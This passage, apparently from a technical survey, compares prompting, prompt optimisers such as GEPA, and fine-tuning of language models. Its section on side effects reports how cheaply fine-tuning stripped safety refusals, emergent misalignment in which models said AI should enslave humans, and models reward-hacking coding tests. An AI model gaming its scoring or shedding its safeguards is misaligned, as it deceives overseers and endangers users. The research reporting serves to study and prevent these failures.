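tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, W_V is the layer's value matrix, and sᵢⱼ is a score that the layer computes from xᵢ and xⱼ using its query and key matrices. Now put a prefix vector u in front. This adds one term to the denominator of every Aᵢⱼ and leaves the numerators alone. If aᵢ is the share of attention that position i now gives to the prefix, then

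A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ and t′ᵢ = aᵢ W_V u + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ.

The attention weights on all other positions shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The output moves towards the fixed vector W_V u, and the text determines only how far it moves.

For example, suppose one attention layer gives 0.6 of its attention to the word "Thursday" in the customer's message and 0.2 to the empty date field in the record. A prefix that takes half of all attention reduces these to 0.3 and 0.1, but the ratio is still three to one. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices could reverse that ratio. The result holds strictly only within one layer, though, because the shifted output can change the attention in the next layer. A longer prefix also allows shifts in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that learned prefixes made little use of them.

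Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix never produced a correct descending sort. Another model had learned four tasks in equal shares (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which one to perform. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same four skills, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on a task absent from the model's pretraining, which combined sorting with adding one, but 1% on counting how often each digit occurred. The researchers concluded that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach entirely new ones.

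A few months later, the same researchers proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, provided the head's fixed weights are right. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains why this is compatible with their earlier result, which sounds like the opposite. In the later result, the prefix works like a table of sample points with the value that the function should have at each. An input token attends mostly to the nearest points and averages their values, so the input tokens never have to change how they attend to one another.

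The head's weights need a special form that ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce, and the prefix might have to be extremely long. For inputs of dimension m, halving the error typically multiplies the number of trained parameters a network needs by about 2^m, but it multiplies Petrov's bound on the prefix length by about 2^(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8, these factors are 256 and more than 10¹¹³. Petrov acknowledges that the bound may be far from the true requirement, but nobody has shown that a prefix of practical length would be enough.

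*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* uses a similar construction on a layer with random weights. The soft prompt makes attention compute a standard statistical estimate, a weighted average over stored points, with a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the layer. If this works in a network that has learned nothing, the soft prompt must contain the function itself. The result shows how much a soft prompt can store, but the shop's owner can't learn much from it about steering a trained assistant.

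Experiments with trained networks support the more modest view. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a predictor was trained on coins, with every possible bias equally likely. A prompt made of coin flips can make this predictor act as if the coin has one particular bias, but not as if it is one of two known coins, because no sequence of flips is evidence for that. Soft prompts consistently improved the predictions but did not remove this limit, whereas training the weights allows more flexibility. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a single fixed transformer layer. Under some assumptions, it constructs two examples, with one token in common, that no soft prompt can make the layer reproduce together.

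The shop's problem probably doesn't require a new skill. A current assistant can tell whether a record contains a date, so the owner needs a method that makes it do so reliably, and even the weaker methods might be enough.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Adapters can change attention patterns because they modify the query and key matrices. It is unclear whether restricting the change to a low rank makes the result worse. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons, which have conflicting results. The researchers who introduced LoRA reported that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. Across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small model, LoRA was on average 1.96 points worse than full fine-tuning. On code and mathematics, Llama-2-7B did worse with adapters of rank 16 and 64 than with full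 fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. In that study, capturing 90% of the variation in the full fine-tuning update required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

Some of this disagreement comes from how people run the comparisons. On one 7-billion-parameter model, adapters matched full fine-tuning when they were added to every linear layer, but not when they were added to only two of the attention matrices. LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is, so a rate that suits one method can make the other perform poorly.

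Alderete and colleagues therefore controlled these settings. They trained two models of 400 million parameters on about 29,000 labelled prompts to classify users' prompts as safe or unsafe. One model was a decoder, which predicts the next token like the models discussed so far, and the other was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once. The adapters had rank 16, covered every linear layer and contained 8.1 million parameters. They ran most configurations with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points better than adapters. When the same search chose the learning rate for both methods, the two performed equivalently on the encoder, within a margin fixed in advance. The search did not cover the decoder, which is the type of model used in today's assistants.

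The text the model was trained to write mattered at least as much. When the adapter-trained decoder also had to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, accuracy rose by 4.0 points and the gap with full fine-tuning closed. A sentence of the same length without content did not help. The study covers one narrow task and small models, so it can't establish that adapters are always enough, but it suggests that an owner who gets poor results from an adapter should check her learning rate and examples before training all the weights.

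### The fine-tuning that became universal

In 2020, Jones placed domain-specific tunings between prompts and single-task fine-tuning on his spectrum. Instruction tuning is a domain-specific tuning, but its domain of general requests and helpful replies covers almost everything people want from an assistant. Developers usually train an assistant on human preferences only after instruction tuning, but Korbak argues that they can do this earlier. In experiments, using human preferences from the start of pretraining tended to work better than introducing them only during fine-tuning.

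The assistant's instruction-following, politeness and refusals of dangerous requests all depend on the weights that the shop's owner is about to change. Her few hundred refund conversations probably include no dangerous requests, so the supervised loss would not increase if the model stopped refusing them.

### What else changes

The simplest side effect of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. In Petrov and colleagues' sorting experiment, full fine-tuning on descending order reduced the model's accuracy on ascending order from 91% to 0%. Forgetting can also happen when fewer parameters are trained. Alderete and colleagues cite work in which LoRA nearly matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning but added new directions to the weights that caused forgetting. A KL penalty limits forgetting on the texts where the developer applies it, and training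 that leaves part of the adaptation to a prompt can also reduce drift.

A model can also learn a rule that is too crude. Alderete and colleagues' trained classifiers did better than a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on prompts like those in the training set, so a developer who tested only on such prompts would have picked a classifier. On adversarial jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the classifiers scored 8 to 23 points lower than the prompted model. They also labelled as unsafe 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model.

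Safety behaviour is particularly easy to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than $0.20. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from under 2% to almost 90%. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction-following datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less. The model is old and providers now screen training data, but screening for harmful examples would not prevent damage from harmless ones.

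In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to open questions that had nothing to do with code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code had no such effect.

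*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) made the effect easier to study by producing it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, with training data that included bad medical advice. Training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it, so the size of the trained part is a poor guide to how far the change in behaviour will spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found activation patterns associated with villainous characters that helped to produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

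These findings resemble the way a prompt gives evidence about what kind of text a model is continuing. An assistant is more likely to write insecure code without telling its user if it is malicious in general, and an optimiser may find one broad change of character more easily than a narrow rule about code. This explanation is plausible but not settled. If it is right, the owner should worry about what her examples imply about the employee who wrote them. Training on replies that confidently invent refund dates could change how the model behaves on other subjects too.

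### The prompt used in training

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's replies contained the same kind of code in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts in the training data.

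Even rewording a training instruction without changing its meaning can have large effects. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and then on a second. They trained 21 versions of each model on the second task, one with the original instruction and the others each with a different paraphrase of it. The wording made almost no difference to scores on the second task, which may be why developers rarely pay attention to it, but scores on the first task and on tasks the models had never seen varied enormously.

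In one case, Llama-2-7b-chat learned to summarise product reviews. With the instruction "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", it scored 65% lower on the earlier task and 55% lower on an unseen task than with the original wording. With "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", it scored 91% higher on the earlier task and 52% higher on the unseen one. These are relative changes, so they look large when the original score is low. Across 120 sequences of tasks, wordings that reduced forgetting also tended to help on unseen tasks.

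Shi and colleagues looked for a way to identify the better prompt wordings before training. Of the ten measures they tried, the best was the loss on the target replies. Wordings that already made those replies likely tended to do less damage to other tasks. This may be because training has less to change in the weights when the target replies are already likely. When a target token has probability 0.2, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −0.8, but at probability 0.95 it is only −0.05.

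Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to behaviour that a developer does not want. Suppose the shop's archive contains warm, helpful replies, but many include invented refund dates, and the owner wants the assistant to learn only the warmth. She could add a line to the system prompt during training saying that this assistant makes up dates, and remove the line afterwards. Because the line already makes invented dates likely, training does little to build the habit into the assistant's general behaviour. The assistant still has to learn the warmth, because the line does not prompt it.

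In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training a model on replies that were in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model still used capitals but answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

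It can also work in reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The cheating led to broader misalignment. A one-line change to the training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced that misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

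Inoculation therefore limits where a bad habit appears without removing it. An assistant trained this way on replies with invented dates would still invent dates when its prompt resembled the one used in training, and a customer could write such a prompt by accident or on purpose. If the owner can find the bad replies in the archive, deleting them is safer.

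## Which works better when prompts and weights are both optimised?

In 2020, Jones could still count the optimiser as an advantage of fine-tuning. Now that prompts have optimisers too, researchers can set both methods the same task and score them the same way. Let φ be the instructions in the prompt, x a task (such as a customer's question with its order record), and r(x, y) the score of reply y. Both methods try to raise

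J(φ, θ) = the average of r(x, y) over tasks x, with y drawn from p_θ(y | φ, x).

Reinforcement learning keeps φ fixed and changes θ, while a prompt optimiser keeps θ fixed and changes φ.

### How prompts got an optimiser

An optimiser can't adjust words in small steps along a gradient, as it does with weights, because there is nothing halfway between "date" and "record". A prompt optimiser therefore has to propose whole prompts and test them, which became practical once language models could write the proposals.

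Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2022) gave a model some solved examples, asked it which instruction would produce them, and kept the instruction that scored best. OPRO (2023) turned this into a loop where the model receives earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. DSPy, the framework that searches for good worked examples, applied the idea to systems of several linked model calls, each with its own prompt. Its optimiser MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and examples. Not all of these additions helped. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, points out that APE already had an optional search over several rounds, which stopped improving after a few and was off by default.

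These optimisers learn mainly from scores. A score of 0 on the lamp question shows that the reply was bad, but not that it named a date missing from the record. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that also uses written feedback. (The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.)

To use GEPA, the shop's owner would supply a simple starting prompt, some customer questions to learn from, a separate validation set for choosing between prompts, and a program that returns a score with a comment. GEPA runs the assistant on a small batch of questions, three in the experiments, and collects its reasoning, replies, scores and comments. A comment might be "the reply says Thursday, but the record contains no date". A language model receives all of this along with the current prompt and writes a revised prompt that includes the lessons from the batch. GEPA then runs the revised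 prompt on the same questions. If the average score goes up, GEPA adds the revision to a pool of candidates and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise it discards the revision. GEPA repeats this process until it has used up its budget of rollouts, which are scored attempts at a task. It then returns the prompt with the best validation average.

GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation question, unless another prompt is at least as good on every question and better on some. Suppose the validation set has four questions. Prompt A gets the first three right, prompt B only the fourth, and prompt C only the second. GEPA drops C, because A gets the second question right and two others as well. It keeps B despite its low average, because A gets the fourth question wrong. It then picks a prompt to revise with probability proportional to the number of questions on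 which that prompt is best, which is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model makes a group of attempts at each task, with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt gets an advantage

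Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of twelve replies about the lamp admits that there is no date and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The honest reply has an advantage of about 3.3, and each of the others about −0.3. If all twelve replies invent a date, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

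Both methods worked on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO trained rank-16 adapters for 500 steps of 48 attempts, which comes to 24,000 rollouts per task. The test scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answering questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | Following exact rules about the output | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
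| HoVer | Finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | Getting help from an outside model without leaking private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, but its lead comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point. For HotpotQA and HoVer, the written feedback listed the documents the system still had to find. GRPO received only a number, so the experiment compares a prompt optimiser with detailed feedback to a weight optimiser without it. This difference reflects what each method can use, but it means the result doesn't show that prompts as such are easier to improve than weights.

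A later experiment suggests that prompt optimisation depends heavily on the feedback it uses. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. With feedback on each aspect of a citation, the optimised prompts also worked on new topics. When the researchers reduced the feedback to a single number, the optimised prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompts.

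GRPO's lead on AIME-2025 is also less reliable than it looks. The test has 30 questions, each attempted five times, so 38% against 32% is a difference of nine correct attempts. When Chen ran the same model on the same benchmark without any optimisation, it scored 47.33%, 20 points above the baseline in the table. Differences in experimental setup can evidently affect scores here more than either optimiser does.

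Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO's full run took 24,000. But GEPA's full run took 3,593 rollouts, and no one could have known at rollout 678 that this prompt would remain the best. Over full runs, GEPA used about 7 times fewer rollouts on IFBench and about 6 times fewer on average. The factor of 35 also comes from a task on which GRPO ended with a lower score than the original prompt.

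Even a sixfold reduction in rollouts is large. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the validation set, so a smaller set might reduce the number further. The result also doesn't depend on using adapters, at least on a shortened version of HoVer, where GEPA had a similar lead over GRPO when GRPO trained all the weights.

### Using the same prompts on another model

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.03 to 62.03. Prompts optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 65.22 with GEPA and 58.67 with MIPROv2. An adapter trained on Qwen3 8B could not have been transferred like this because it fits only that model's weight matrices.

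This seems to conflict with Malmqvist's finding that the effects of single adjectives carry over poorly between models. The results probably differ because of what the prompts contain. The starting prompt for one step of HotpotQA contained little more than an instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the first search had usually covered only one of the things in the question, and that the query should target whatever was missing. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question asked about the wider region, the model should search for the region. This advice is about the task, so any model that can follow it should benefit.

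The gains from transfer were uneven, however. HotpotQA rose by 27.67 points, which accounts for just over half of the average gain, while IFBench and the two mathematics benchmarks each rose by only one to three points.

### Training the prompt and the weights together

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include Lakshya Agrawal and Matei Zaharia from the GEPA team, are less optimistic about prompts. They write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that changing the context alone typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights. They propose fast-slow training, which updates both the prompts and the weights. The prompts are the fast part because a few rollouts can change them, and the weights are the slow part.

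Training runs in cycles. At the start of each, GEPA uses GPT-5.2 to revise the prompts for the current model and returns four or eight prompts with different strengths. Six steps of reinforcement learning follow. In each step, the model attempts every problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts, and training compares all eight with one another. An attempt can therefore score higher because it had a better prompt or because the model happened to sample a better answer. GEPA then revises the current prompts again for the model with its updated weights.

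Tiwari and colleagues tested this mainly on models from the Qwen3 8B family. The tasks were CodeIO (predicting what a Python function returns), Polaris (a set of mathematics problems) and HoVer-hard (a difficult version of HoVer). They also tried simpler combinations of the two optimisers, which gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
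| Original model, GEPA prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, original prompt | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning with that prompt | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-slow training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat prompt optimisation on both tasks. Starting reinforcement learning from an optimised prompt gave no lasting benefit, because the model eventually learned the same things through its weights. Scores rose by a further two or three points only when the prompts were revised throughout training. On HoVer-hard, putting much more effort into the initial prompt did not close the gap.

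To estimate where each method would end up with unlimited training, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the accuracy after C amount of training, R₀ is the accuracy at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of training at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Fast-slow training had a higher ceiling than reinforcement learning on CodeIO (47.4% versus 43.0%), Polaris (49.2% versus 46.4%) and HoVer-hard (25.0% versus 17.3%).

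These ceilings are estimates, and measured scores can exceed them. In a shorter run with the larger Qwen3-32B, the fitted ceiling for reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard was 19.9%, although the model had already reached 21.0% during training. At 8 billion parameters, the HoVer-hard ceilings differ by 7.7 points, more than twice the difference between the best measured scores in the table. Fast-slow training probably ends up higher, but only by a few points.

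### Drift and learning a second task

At the same accuracy, fast-slow training kept the model closer to the original than reinforcement learning alone did, with a KL divergence up to 70% lower. This held on CodeIO, HoVer and a set of physics questions, but on Polaris both methods moved the model equally far from the original.

Part of the reason is that some of what the system learned stayed in the prompt. On CodeIO, the weights from fast-slow training scored 43.1% with their own prompt but only 25.1% with the original prompt, little better than the untrained model. The weights from reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% with the original prompt. Anyone using fast-slow training would therefore have to keep the prompt and the weights together. Even another good prompt may not work as well. On HoVer-hard, the fast-slow weights scored 21.2% with their own prompt and 17.9% with one that GEPA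 had optimised for the original model.

Fine-tuning without regard to later prompts can cause the opposite problem. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Two of the models had undergone supervised fine-tuning on verified Verilog designs with reasoning. These two did well with each benchmark's plain prompt, but four kinds of more elaborate prompt, which asked for structured output, a rewritten specification or explicit reasoning, lowered their chance of getting at least one of ten attempts right by 17 to 39 percentage points. Many of the general models improved with structured prompts. Fine-tuning may have weakened the two models' ability to follow instructions, so anyone who plans to fine-tune a model and then optimise its prompt should check that it still responds to prompts.

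Tiwari and colleagues also tested how well a trained model could learn a new task. They trained one copy of a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another with fast-slow training, then gave both 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. The score of the copy first trained with reinforcement learning fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The copy first trained with fast-slow training did nearly as well as a model without the earlier training. When the first task was physics, the difference between the two copies was much smaller, with final scores of 19.9% and 24.2%.

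In another test, a single run switched from HoVer to CodeIO after 200 steps and to physics after 400. Reinforcement learning got stuck on CodeIO at about 20%, while fast-slow training reached about 40%. Adding a KL penalty to keep the weights close to the original model did not help reinforcement learning (20.2%), and neither did mixing in problems from the earlier task (19.1%). A new GEPA prompt at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2%. So most of the benefit on CodeIO came from having a prompt that suited the new task, and the smaller change in the weights may be more of a side effect than the cause. Fast-slow training's advantage was weaker when the tasks ran in reverse order. It still had the better average, but reinforcement learning did better on the last task, HoVer.

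### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers differ mainly in how long the weights were trained. In the GEPA comparison, reinforcement learning stopped after 24,000 rollouts. Most of the fast-slow experiments used 256 rollouts per reinforcement learning step, so 24,000 would cover about 94 steps. The CodeIO scores in the table come from step 1,100, after roughly 280,000 rollouts. Prompt optimisation usually scored higher than reinforcement learning after short training but fell behind after long training.

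The task also matters. A prompt can quickly supply information that fits in a few paragraphs, such as what to search for next or which mistakes to avoid, but it is less likely to improve a model's long calculations. On Polaris, fast-slow training raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of that gain came from the weights. This fits Petrov and colleagues' finding that learned prefixes can bring out and combine skills but not teach entirely new ones. The Polaris result isn't a clean test, though, because the model used was worse at following instructions than the standard Qwen3 8B and so probably got less out of any prompt.

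Reinforcement learning can't get started when every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues gave a small model a path-finding puzzle with 25 possible first moves, only one of which led to the goal. With sixteen attempts at each of 50 puzzles, it solved none. Every reward was zero, so every advantage was zero too. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's score stayed near zero for about 250 steps. In fast-slow training, GEPA used written feedback on where each path had failed to improve the instructions. The model began to solve some puzzles after about 50 steps, which gave reinforcement learning successes to use in training the weights.

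The shop's owner has a few hundred conversations and can describe her problem in writing, so she should start with the prompt. The experiments don't show whether optimising prompts or weights would work better on a leading commercial model, because both papers report weight training only on open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

These comparisons are about performing a task, but prompting and fine-tuning can also differ in how well they let a model use new facts. Suppose the shop sends all returned lamps, and nothing else, to its Leeds depot. An assistant fine-tuned on sentences of the form "returned lamps go to Leeds" may answer correctly when asked where lamps go, but fail when asked what the Leeds depot handles. The second question is easy if the sentence is in the prompt.

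In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting. They invented facts that no model could have learned in pretraining and supplied them either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. The test questions required simple inferences, such as reversing a relation or combining two statements. Overall, models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from facts in the prompt, but fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

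Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the training data. For the shop, this would mean also training on sentences such as "the Leeds depot handles returned lamps". Keeping the facts in the prompt is simpler, so fine-tuning on them makes more sense when there are too many to include each time.

### When there is something for a prompt optimiser to learn

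Prompt optimisation improves some tasks a lot and others hardly at all. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain this by how clearly an optimiser can tell good prompts from bad ones. Suppose it tests N prompts on one question and samples M replies for each. Prompt n produces a correct reply with probability pₙ, and the optimiser estimates this by the share of correct replies, r̂ₙ. The expected variance of these estimates is

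E[Var(r̂)] = ((N − 1) / N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The first term is noise from sampling only a few replies. The second is the real difference between the prompts, which is what the optimiser needs to find.

For example, suppose two of the owner's prompts succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and she samples four replies with each. The noise term is about 0.031, roughly twelve times the real-difference term of 0.0025, so noise will often make the worse prompt look better. With 128 replies each, the noise term falls to about 0.001. If the prompts instead succeed 10% and 90% of the time, four replies each are plenty, because the noise term is about 0.011 and the real-difference term is 0.16.

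Gao and colleagues sampled 16 system prompts for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The differences in accuracy between prompts were much larger than the noise on IFBench, but smaller than the noise on AIME. The researchers then trained a model to write prompts, using the Qwen3 model's accuracy as the reward. This improved accuracy on IFBench but not on AIME. GEPA also improved the Qwen3 model's accuracy only on IFBench.

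On AIME, adding training questions made it harder to tell which prompts were better. A prompt that helps with one mathematics question can hurt on another, so the prompts' averages become nearly equal over many questions. On IFBench, good prompts tended to help with most questions. For AIME, Gao and colleagues therefore selected the two questions on which the prompts differed most and trained only on those. The resulting prompt also worked well on other reasoning benchmarks and outperformed GEPA's.

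The shop's problem probably resembles IFBench. An instruction to check the record before giving a date should help with almost every refund question, so its benefit wouldn't average out.

Wording can still matter when ordinary prompts produce similar results. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for an instruction that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task. The search found one that included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its replies by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, so its mathematics may have been unharmed.

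### How much of the optimiser is necessary?

GEPA combines written feedback, revision and a pool of varied prompts, but it also tries many prompts and keeps the best. Chen tested how well this last part works on its own. The control method shows a language model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, scores the prompt on a validation set and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It never revises a prompt or examines why one failed.

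On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control and GEPA both averaged 61.14 across the six benchmarks. The control used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the control led on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 62.46 and the control 62.05.

These are single runs, and the exact tie is partly an accident of the budgets. The control scored 45.67 in its first run on HoVer, with 620 rollouts, so Chen increased the budget to 7,068 and it scored 54.67. Using the first score would have lowered the control's average to 59.64. But Chen also left a longer, higher-scoring run on HotpotQA out of the average. The audit shows that a far simpler procedure can achieve much of GEPA's gain, though not that the methods are equivalent. Gains over an unoptimised prompt are therefore weak evidence for any particular feature of an optimiser.

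The audit included a similar test of StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. Leaving that model untrained made no clear difference on text classification and cut the cost to about a third. Training it helped on a broad exam benchmark and on tasks with more open-ended answers.

### Overfitting the prompt

The best prompt from an automatic search, like the best of fifty handwritten ones, usually owes part of its score to luck. Suppose the owner tests thirty prompts on twenty messages each, and each prompt's true accuracy is 50%. The luckiest will typically get 14 or 15 right, so she will think its accuracy is 70% or more. Testing more prompts on the same messages makes this overestimate worse. In Chen's longer run on LiveBench-Math, the control found prompts with higher validation scores but lower test scores.

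Chen's largest gap was on IFBench, where the selected prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the IFBench test deliberately uses kinds of rules absent from the training and validation data. The shop could see a similar drop, since future customers may ask about things missing from its archive.

A prompt optimiser that has access to training examples could write their answers into the prompt. Lumer and colleagues tested for this with their research agent. They gave GEPA 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and kept 500 tasks on entirely different topics for the final test. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 on whether they were correct and whether the citations supported them. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks, but less than half as much on the test tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781. The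 test gain was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, and two further runs with different random seeds also produced significant gains. The new prompt improved results on 287 test tasks but made them worse on 147.

Nearly half of the winning prompt's words were answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues think the validation gain was so much larger because prompts were chosen using only 24 tasks and a noisy judge. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the training and validation tasks shared no topics and the answers didn't improve the agent's score even on the training questions they came from.

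The useful part of the prompt was a set of general rules about searching and citing. When the researchers wrote those rules by hand, they got most of the same gain. The owner could edit an optimised prompt in a similar way, by keeping the rules that make sense to her, deleting the memorised answers, and testing the shorter version on new conversations.

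## How do models that write prompts for other models work?

GEPA uses an ordinary language model to revise prompts and starts a new search for every task. Developers can instead train a model to write prompts. Its weights then store what tends to work, so it can handle a new request or task without a search. Jones predicted rewriting models of this kind in 2020. They don't need access to the target model's weights, so they also work with commercial models that accept only text.

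### One prompt per request or one per task

Let q_ψ be a rewriting model with weights ψ, and p_θ the target model. The rewriting model can work on every request x, which gives

x′ ~ q_ψ(· | x) and then y ~ p_θ(· | x′),

where ~ means "sampled from". Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a model called BPO that replaces each request with a new version. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, did the same with a different kind of training data. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, kept the request as it was and trained "advisor models" to add advice to it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-R1*, trained a small model that questions the target over several turns and then writes the final answer itself.

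The rewriting model can also work just once, turning some information T about a task into a prompt u that the target uses for every request:

u ~ q_ψ(· | T) and then y ~ p_θ(· | u, x) for each x.

PRewrite (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites a prompt for a whole class of problems. PRL (2025) trains a model to write prompts from task descriptions alone, and Prompt-MII (2025) trains one on many datasets to write them from labelled examples. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, object that none of these three models receives any record of how the target model behaves, so none can tailor its prompt to the target's mistakes. Their system, Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering, writes a prompt after reading the target's scored attempts.

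| System | What the rewriting model receives | What training favours | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | The request | Rewrites like those ChatGPT wrote after comparing a good and a bad answer | One pass through a 7-billion-parameter model |
| P-Aligner | The request | The best rewrite found by a search over the worst | One pass through a 3-billion-parameter model, about 0.1 seconds |
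| Advisor Models | The request and, in some versions, the target's first attempt or recent actions | A high score for the target's final output | One or more pieces of advice and, in one version, a second answer from the target |
| Prompt-R1 | The request and the target's replies so far | A correct final answer from the small model | Several exchanges between the two models |
| RLPE | Ten scored attempts at the task | High accuracy by the target with the new prompt | None, except that the target reads a longer prompt |

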